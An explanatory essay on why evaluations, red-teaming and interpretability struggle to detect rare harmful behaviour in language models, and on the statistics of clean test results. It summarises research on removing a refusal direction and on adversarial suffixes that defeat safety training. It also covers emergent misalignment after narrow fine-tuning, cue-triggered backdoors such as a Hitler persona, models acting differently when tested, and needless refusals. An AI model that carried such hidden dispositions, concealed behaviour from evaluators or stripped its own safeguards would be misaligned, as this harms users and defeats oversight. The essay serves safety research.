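# Whether interpretability, red-teaming and evaluations can keep up with rare behaviour in large AI models

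## The argument that searching for hidden behaviour falls behind

In AI safety, detection means finding the harmful things a model does, or their internal causes, and then fixing or containing them. Most of this work on large language models takes one of three forms. Evaluations score a model's behaviour on a set of test situations. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the model behave badly. Interpretability is the study of the model's internal computation. All three have trouble with rare behaviour, meaning behaviour so infrequent that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it. According to one argument, this problem gets worse as models grow, because the number of ways something rare could go wrong increases faster than anyone can check them.

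### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for each token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A small piece of software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, until a draw produces a token that marks the end of the answer. If $c$ is the query and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the single draws:

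$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c)$$

For every query, the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers, and a reply is one draw from it. Suppose that a request for help with a scam leads to the first token "I" (as in "I can't help with that") 999 times in 1,000, and to "Sure" once. After "Sure" is drawn, the model computes every later probability from a text that already begins with that word, so an answer that was very improbable at the outset may now be likely.

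The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the output. At temperature 1.0 the software samples from the probabilities unchanged, and lower settings favour the more likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same query gets the same answer.

The difference can be large. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any trick wording to get round the models' safety training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A classifier judged the answers, and over 10,000 draws even a classifier that errs once in 10,000 would flag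 about one harmless answer per request, so the higher figures may include some false alarms. (Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms can't be the whole story: at that error rate, well over half of its requests would have shown a hit.)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Testers can miss a failure because nobody tried the query that produces it, or because they tried the query, got a safe response and passed it, though it can still fail on another sample. Below, "route" means the whole combination of input, internal computation and chance that ends in a given behaviour.

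### What each method returns when it finds nothing

An evaluation runs a model through a fixed or sampled set of situations and scores the results. The test distribution of these situations may differ a good deal from the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which situations arise in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) complain that test suites are often too narrow and often use prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, which is called evaluation awareness, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review. If an evaluation finds nothing, the result is zero cases in a given number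 of trials. That supports a statement about rates, such as the hypothesis that Williams and colleagues preregistered for ChatGPT traffic, which was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. This hypothesis would still hold if a new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred at a rate of one in a million.

A red team starts from a bad outcome and searches for an input that causes it, adjusting its attempts to the model's responses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated attacker, working without a human expert, found 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, suggests thinking of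 a red team as a process that produces inputs, each with some probability. Finding no failures is then evidence that this process seldom produces an input that causes one. The chance may still be above zero, and the evidence does not cover users with more time or other ideas, because they produce inputs by a different process.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes between input and output. They look for features, which are directions or patterns in this internal activity that represent something recognisable, such as a refusal or a false statement. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. According to this summary, developers have begun to use simple probes, which detect one property from the internal activity, in some products, but more ambitious techniques are not yet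 ready for most safety-critical work. A clean result means that researchers recognised nothing harmful in the parts of the computation they examined, on the inputs they ran. The parts they could not decode could still contain something harmful, and interpretability researchers disagree about how much of the computation will always remain undecoded.

### The argument in five premises

1. Some serious harms arise only on a tiny share of routes.
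2. The number of routes grows with the size of the model, the length of its context (the text it can take in at once) and the autonomy with which it acts.
3. The effort that goes into inspection grows more slowly than the number of routes.
4. A search that has not covered the routes cannot rule out harm on those it missed.
5. So the assurance that detection gives falls as models grow.

The fifth line is the conclusion of the other four, but it has its own number because it is the claim people go on to use.

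The first premise rests on the fact that developers mostly train and measure models on averages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model's average performance can improve smoothly while the model still fails catastrophically on rare cases that matter for safety. With enough use, even very unlikely failures can be expected to happen. Angell and colleagues calculate in a footnote that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. The footnote also puts the chance of at least one on a given day at about 1, but it is nearer 63%, since some days bring two or three and others none. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that looks safe in a small trial but gives out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

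Rare failures can also become much more likely when conditions change, as Hilton (2025) stressed in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work. The example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model never fails on tests that contain no sign of that year, but its failure rate could be anything once 2032 begins.

The second premise rests on how quickly possibilities multiply. Each additional token of context multiplies the number of possible inputs by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible inputs of only ten tokens, though most are gibberish. A larger model also has more internal parts that can be active together, and so more possible combinations of them. A model that works as an agent runs a command, reads the result and acts again, so what it does also depends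 on the state of the outside world at every step. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* links the growing need for good oversight to the move to long tasks that systems carry out on their own.

Supporters of the third premise, that inspection grows more slowly, can point to some expert opinion. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* covers the same international review as the press release, the work of more than 100 independent experts, and reports the conclusion that existing safety practices cannot keep up with the growth in capabilities. The full UK report, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, NGOs and universities. Taylor counts more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and says it probably will unless someone intervenes. Both documents support a claim close to the third premise,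 but not the premise itself. Taylor and colleagues worry mainly that today's models will lose useful properties, such as reasoning in text people can read. They do not compare the number of routes with the number of inspectors.

The fourth premise is a point of logic. The Alignment Research Center applies it to models by arguing that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and that methods that rely on finding bad inputs therefore cannot give confidence that a system will never behave catastrophically.

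### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People tend to use this argument to make two different claims. The weak one is that detection cannot prove the absence of harmful behaviour. The strong one, which is the argument's fifth premise, is that the useful assurance detection gives shrinks with scale.

The weak conclusion is much older than language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Dijkstra wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could therefore try only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases.

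Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, points out that trying every input of a function with finitely many inputs proves it correct. The weak conclusion applies to searches that don't try every input, which for a language model means every search anyone will ever run. Language models are also harder to test than the multiplier because a working multiplier always gives the same product for the same pair of numbers, while a model sampled at temperature 1.0 may answer a query safely once and unsafely the next time.

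Dijkstra concluded that engineers should stop treating the mechanism as a black box, not that reliability was hopeless. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes how someone who studies the internal structure can reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, and so needs far fewer tests. He wanted programmers to structure their programs to allow this. A language model's internal structure comes from training, so no programmer lays it out in that way. Still, the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate risk from a network's internals without first finding a bad input, an approach that resembles Dijkstra's remedy.

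Logic alone cannot establish the strong conclusion, because it is a claim about how inspection and the number of routes grow. If inspection kept pace with the number of routes, or if assurance did not depend on the share of routes that a search covers, the strong conclusion would fail and the weak one would stand. Dijkstra made a different point about scale. He reasoned that if each of $N$ components is correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like $p^N$. If each component is 99.9% likely to be right, a program of 1,000 components has a 37% chance of being right throughout, and one of 10,000 has a chance of about one in 22,000. Programmers should therefore expect more faults in larger programs, but this calculation does not measure how hard those faults are to find.

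### Finding, estimating and proving

The force of the argument depends on why someone is searching for hidden behaviour. Someone who only wants to find a failure needs a single instance. Once a red team has an input that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer can fix the fault or hold back the release, even if there are other routes that nobody has tried. The first two premises imply that a red team is less likely to find such an input, but finding one is still just as useful.

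Estimating how often failures occur is a different task from searching for them. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They argue that this largely replaces the problem of coverage with those of drawing a large enough sample and reliably spotting misbehaviour in it. The estimate then depends on how rare the failure is and how closely the sample resembles later use, not on the number of possible conversations. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the frequency even of failures so rare that nobody can produce an example.

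The fourth premise applies in full to proving that a model has no failures, whether the model is small or large. An incomplete search cannot prove this, however long it runs, unless the searcher also knows something about the structure of what they are searching.

A printed telephone directory shows how useful such knowledge is. Dijkstra, who lived in a small village, remarked that he could find the owner of a telephone number by scanning a few columns, but that doing the same in a large city would be a major undertaking. The size of the city hardly matters when the search starts from a name. In an alphabetical directory of a million subscribers, a reader who opens the book in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name and repeats the step needs about 20 looks, and doubling the number of subscribers adds only one. Those 20 looks can also establish that a name is missing, even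 though the reader has seen almost none of the book. A reader who has only a number and stops halfway through has an even chance of having found its owner, if the number is listed. That chance is useful, but the reader has learned nothing about the remaining pages. The five premises describe a search by number, and they are weaker wherever failures are ordered in a way that a searcher can use.

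## How large the space of rare behaviour is

The second premise is that the routes to a given behaviour multiply as a model gets larger, takes in longer texts and acts with more autonomy. How far this is true depends on what one counts. The size of the space could mean the number of possible input and output texts, the share of real use that ends in harm, or the number of separate flaws in the model, and these need not grow together.

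### Three measures of size

The count of possible texts is the easiest to define. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ different sequences of $L$ tokens.

The harmful probability is the chance that a query taken at random from real use gets a harmful answer. Let $d(c)$ be the share of real queries with the wording $c$, let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability of the answer $x$, as before, and let $h(x, c)$ equal 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then the harmful probability is

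$$\mu = \sum_c d(c) \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x, c)$$

The inner sum is the elicitation probability of a single query, and the outer sum averages that probability over the queries users send. A small $\mu$ can therefore mean that every query carries a slight risk, or that a few queries carry a high risk but users rarely send them.

The number of causes is harder to define. A workable rule is that two failures have the same cause if one change to the model or its training data removes both and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Without the last condition, all failures would have the same cause, because deleting the model removes them all. The number of causes is then the number of separate repairs a developer would have to make.

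One of these quantities can easily change without the others. Doubling the maximum length of an answer squares the number of possible texts, but changes nothing else if the model still ends its answers where it did before. In Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once it detects the year 2032, the harmful probability jumps when that year begins, although no new text has become possible and the model has no new fault. Or suppose a developer repairs a fault that spoils one conversation in 1,000, and the repair introduces 100 unrelated faults that each spoil one in a million. The number of causes rises from 1 to 100, while the harmful probability falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

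### Ten tokens and a thousand tokens

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that this allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Each further token multiplies the count by 50,257, so there are about $10^{4701}$ sequences of a thousand tokens, which is perhaps 750 words of English.

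Almost none of these sequences will ever occur. Even at ten billion answers a day, a century of use would produce fewer than $10^{15}$ answers. A model also spreads its probability very unevenly. If its uncertainty at each step is, on average, equivalent to a choice among three equally likely tokens, then nearly all of its probability falls on about $3^{1000}$ answers of a thousand tokens, or $10^{477}$. That is still far too many to read, but only one part in $10^{4224}$ of the full count.

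Many sequences can also share one cause. For example, about $2 \times 10^{43}$ ten-token answers contain a given token. Their combined probability might still be only one in a billion, close to that of the rarest events on which Yang and colleagues tested their estimation method. A developer could remove all of these sequences by blocking that one token.

Yang and colleagues explain that computing the exact probability that an unfinished text will end in a given event would require adding up the probabilities of all its possible continuations, and there can be $V^{L-\ell}$ of those after $\ell$ tokens. Sampling avoids that sum but introduces some uncertainty.

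The number of possible runs, $V^L$, also does not depend on the size of the model. Given the text so far, a model's internal computation is fixed (apart from small numerical noise), so runs can differ only in the tokens that users supply and the tokens that are sampled at random. A network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) therefore has no more possible runs than one with a billion, if both have the same vocabulary and maximum length. Longer contexts raise the count, and so does autonomy, because everything an agent reads from the outside world adds tokens to its context. If a larger model has more routes to harm because of its size alone, the increase must be in the number of causes.

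The probability of a harmful answer doesn't simply follow model size either. In the repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, gave at least one harmful answer to 99.5% of requests, compared with 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27.1% for Phi-4, the largest of the three. The developers trained these models differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that bigger models don't always fail on more requests. The same team found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so $\mu$ depends a good deal on how people phrase their requests.

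### One direction for refusal, or several

The best-known evidence that causes are few comes from research on how chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. At each layer of such a network, the state of the computation is a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other:

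$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one difference that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. To remove that direction from the model, they subtracted from every activation $a$ the part that lies along it, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

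If an activation had only two components, $(3, 4)$, and the direction were $(1, 0)$, the result would be $(0, 4)$.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the team removed the direction. Afterwards, refusals dropped sharply and unsafe answers appeared. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one of Google's Gemma models then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The team also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that attackers add to a request to defeat safety training, suppress the same direction. A vast number of different inputs may therefore succeed by suppressing this one direction.

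The experiment included a rough test of whether model size matters. With the direction permanently removed from their weights and no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation), Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters complied with 74.8%, 74.8% and 79.2% of 159 harmful tasks, so the removal was as effective on the largest model as on the smallest. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters complied with 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9% without a system prompt, but with only 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% when given the default one, which contains safety guidelines. The single direction evidently doesn't account for all of the Llama-2 family's protection. All of these tests used greedy decoding, so they don't show whether the harmful answers that an unmodified model gives once in 10,000 draws have the same origin.

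Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found more directions, as they report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by using optimisation instead of taking a difference of averages. They found cones, wedge-shaped regions of the space of activations, in which every direction they sampled controlled refusal to some degree. These cones had up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Even a five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so the count depends on whether one counts directions or dimensions.

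Five dimensions may reflect fewer than five mechanisms, because removing one direction can weaken another in later layers even if the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that passed. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these directions at once produced more harmful answers. Removing four produced more than removing the original single direction, and removing further directions added little. The team can't rule out that its search missed other directions.

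In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of eleven sets of requests, some harmful and others merely incomplete or beyond what the model can do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet adding any of the eleven had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety.

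A model's recognition of harm may also be separate from its refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one internal direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. An attack can suppress the refusal while the internal signal of harm remains.

So the count for refusal has risen from one to several, with a shared core, which is still tiny compared with $10^{47}$. But developers train this safeguard into a model deliberately and on many examples, so one might expect it to be better organised than unintended faults.

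### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Some unintended behaviour is also well organised. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

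Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tried eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. They then gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car maintenance advice proposed a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

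The team looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features, drawn here from a set of 2.1 million. They selected about 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then tested whether adding each feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment and whether subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. The change in its activity separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones without error.

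Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, since that makes the training answers more probable, and the model takes on those characters' other habits too. The damage was easy to undo, as training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

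This is strong evidence that thousands of different bad answers can share a cause, but the team stopped at ten features, and different training sets raised different mixtures of them. None of the patterns of misbehaviour matched what any single feature produced. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. It reports moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that fine-tuning caused on training prompts and those it caused on test prompts.

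The known causes of failure are also subject to a selection effect. They will tend to be the broad ones, even if most causes are narrow, because a broad cause produces many failures and is soon found, while a narrow one may produce none that anybody sees. Researchers noticed emergent misalignment because it was common enough to show up on a short list of questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied an easy case, since the behaviour was known and simple to elicit, and the brief fine-tuning was likely to make it the most prominent change inside the model.

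### Misalignment tied to a context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models for emergent misalignment after applying measures meant to prevent or cure it. The treated models seemed fine on the usual test questions, but they often showed misalignment when the researchers altered the questions to resemble the harmful training examples.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other dishes were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and these went well beyond bad recipes. Other combinations of training and cue gave the following rates.

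| Fine-tuning | Usual test questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 25.0%, with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41%, with the same instruction |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1%, with a remark that the answer is for a class |

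The second row suggests that the easy cure Wang and colleagues reported may be incomplete. They needed about 120 good examples to eliminate misaligned answers on their 44 prompts, whereas Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 and still found some misaligned answers when the right cue was present. The extra training had greatly reduced the harmful probability but may not have removed the cause. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such a cue, and 0.41% of those produced a misaligned answer, there would be about one misaligned answer in 2.4 million conversations, some 70 times rarer than the threshold of three in 100,000 that Williams and colleagues used.

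A cue can also trigger behaviour that nobody wrote into the training data. In a study of what they called weird generalization, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting instruction, together with about 3,000 ordinary examples. This created a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. With the formatting, the model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned, but otherwise it behaved as usual.

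Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which was meant to explain away the odd answers. They then asked the models their name, still with the special formatting. With no system prompt, most of the models never or hardly ever named Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the explanation. With the explanatory prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters led the models to name Hitler in a substantial share of answers. A request to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models and produced a rate of 90% in others, though the models differed only in the random numbers used in training. A differently worded explanation worked much better, and the team treats these results as a range of what can happen rather than a pattern to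 expect.

Each experiment seems to involve one disposition, a character that behaves badly in many ways, and an open-ended set of cues that bring it out. If a developer can remove the character itself, all the cues become harmless together, and there was only one cause. If training only teaches the model to suppress the character under the cues the developer thought of, every other cue has to be fixed separately and counts as its own cause. Experiments that mixed good and bad training data hint that the disposition can be detected. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, although their misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on data with 5% insecure code was already misaligned under the coding cue. The two teams mixed their data differently, so the match is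 only suggestive.

### Separate faults from separate data

Other faults look unrelated to one another. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one thing, but a model may also learn accidental patterns in the data. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

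The team traced several such faults in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that its developer, Ai2, made other companies' models. The source was 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, out of about 940,000 training prompts. The model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because about 250 examples taught it to reject similarly worded false claims about inventions. It answers in code when a question uses very formal language. One such formal word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

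These count as separate causes under the rule above, since fixing one would presumably leave the others in place. Murray and colleagues tested a fix in the inventions case. Removing the examples that rejected false claims, or adding examples that accepted true ones, made the model deny fewer true facts. But the faults were partly related. The 250 examples belonged to a set of about 11,000 that trained the model to push back against users, and removing the whole set lowered its general tendency to contradict.

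Most of the faults the team found are embarrassing rather than dangerous: a needless refusal, a program nobody wanted, a cold reply to someone in distress. They still bear on the second premise, because they suggest that a few hundred examples among nearly a million can create a new cause. To trace faults, the team sorted the features of training queries, such as formal language or a question about a model's maker, into 25,000 groups. If any one of these could become a cue, there are 25,000 candidates, and if pairs can act together, there are about 312 million more. Most will have no effect, but the number to check grows with the variety of the data, even if the model stays the same size.

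### Whether larger models have more causes

To test directly whether larger models have more causes of failure, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same data. The data has to be the same because larger models usually get more of it, and the Tülu 3 results suggest that data alone could add causes. Researchers would search each model for failures with the same effort, then remove one internal direction or one group of training examples at a time and note which failures disappeared together. Failures that disappeared together would count as having one cause. Any search misses some failures, so researchers would also have to check whether doubling the effort kept turning up new causes. They could plant a known number of faults beforehand to see how well the procedure recovers them.

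None of the studies above did this. Wollschläger and colleagues came nearest when they compared models from the Qwen 2.5 family, between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. As they demanded cones of more dimensions, control over refusal weakened at every size, but it weakened faster in the smaller models, so larger models appear to have room for more directions that control refusal. The authors suggest that this is because larger models have wider activations, 5,120 numbers at each position in the 14-billion model against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. If width is what matters, the growth is slow, since the number of parameters rose about ninefold and the width only a little more than threefold. (Width is not a hard limit, though, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.)

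Each dimension of the refusal cone gives someone with access to a model's internals a way to switch refusal off, but ordinary inputs may never act on it, so it does not necessarily cause harm in use. Wollschläger and colleagues tested one of their independent directions by searching for suffixes that suppressed it. The suffixes they found got harmful answers 36% of the time, so a user can suppress at least that direction through a prompt.

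Murray and colleagues ran the same automated search on three models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of capability and price. The share of the search's final queries that led a model to wrongly contradict the user fell from 52% for Haiku to 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus. The shares that led to unwanted code were 28%, 15% and 32%, with no trend. These percentages measure how often a search succeeded, so a model with one large fault could score higher than one with fifty small faults.

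## What a clean test result proves

An evaluator can use a clean random sample to put an upper limit on how often a model fails, even when the sample covers almost none of the possible texts. The harmful probability $\mu$ is a proportion, so the evaluator does not have to count those texts or the model's faults. The fourth premise still holds, since an incomplete search cannot rule out harm on the routes it missed.

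### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of occasions, and an evaluator tests it on $n$ occasions, each chosen independently from the same mix. One test comes out clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ do with probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, fewer than one such run of tests in 20 would come out clean. After a clean run, statisticians therefore say that the rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below $3/n$, which would also depend on what the evaluator knew beforehand.)

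A model that passes a million tests could still have a failure rate of three in a million. If it answers a billion queries a day, that could mean 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't determine it.

The formula also gives the number of tests needed to establish a target failure rate. To show that a model will produce fewer than one expected failure in $N$ uses, an evaluator has to show that the failure rate is below $1/N$, which takes about $3N$ clean tests. At a billion queries a day, that is three billion tests to cover one day and more than a trillion to cover a year. An expected number just below one still leaves a chance of up to 63% that at least one failure occurs. To show a 95% chance of no failures, an evaluator needs about $60N$ clean tests.

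These formulas don't include the model's size or the number of texts it could produce. A million clean random tests put the same upper limit on the failure rate of a trillion-parameter agent as on that of a toy model, so a larger number of possible texts does not in itself weaken this assurance. Heavier use does weaken it, because if a model gets ten times the traffic and the public will accept only the same number of failures, the evaluator needs ten times as many clean tests.

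The tests also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each has a million results but only 1,000 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a fault, the evaluator's set has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt, and rerunning the same set won't reveal the fault.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, applied this arithmetic to flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such software was typically required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need about 114 years to accumulate that many hours, and about 340 years with the threefold margin.

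Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to fit a curve to the falling number of failures as programmers repair a program, and extrapolate it, but this too takes too much testing when failure rates are so low. The second is to have several teams write the program separately, so that one version can still work when another fails. This multiplies the reliability only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can confirm by experiment when failures are so rare.

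Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no particular expectation about a program's failure rate and then sees no failures in $t$ hours, the chance of no failures in the next $t$ hours is only even. Likewise, after $n$ clean tests, the chance that the next $N$ uses will all be clean is roughly $n/(n+N)$. After a million clean tests, the chance of a billion clean uses is about one in 1,000.

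The best-known recent version concerns driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers'. Mileage alone doesn't show whether a low injury rate implies a low death rate.

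### What prior evidence can add

All these calculations start from ignorance, and engineers are rarely ignorant. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any testing, that a program contains a certain fault, and let $p$ be the failure rate that the fault would cause. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the fault is there as

$$\frac{\pi (1-p)^n}{\pi (1-p)^n + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a fault would cause an average of one failure in a million runs, and engineers are 90% sure it is absent. A million clean runs would reduce the probability that the fault is present from 10% to about 4%. If the engineers had started at 50%, the same runs would reduce it only to about 27%. Evidence gathered before testing can therefore lower the probability of a fault as much as millions of clean runs.

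In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues replied to the driving calculations by pointing out that earlier analyses ignored everything known before road testing began. Their method uses a few modest prior claims about the car's safety and assumes the worst about the rest, so that the result does not rely on optimistic guesses.

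Littlewood and Strigini had already considered prior evidence and were less optimistic. To be confident in a million hours of operation after a thousand hours of testing, one must have been almost that confident before testing began. They doubted that a developer's track record or the quality of its working methods could justify such strong confidence. Anyone who relies on the Bayesian reply must therefore defend the prior probability with evidence about the design or about similar systems.

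For a new language model, the obvious evidence of that kind is the record of the model it replaces.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested how well the old model's record predicts a new model's behaviour, along with their own method, deployment simulation. They pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep the conversation up to that point (the prefix) and delete the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed, and graders, which are AI models with written instructions, count the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the counts with the forecast.

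The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about using a tool. The team excluded business customers, developers who connect their own software to the models, users of the coding agent Codex and all conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

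The forecasts were compared with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing set of "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The other was the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

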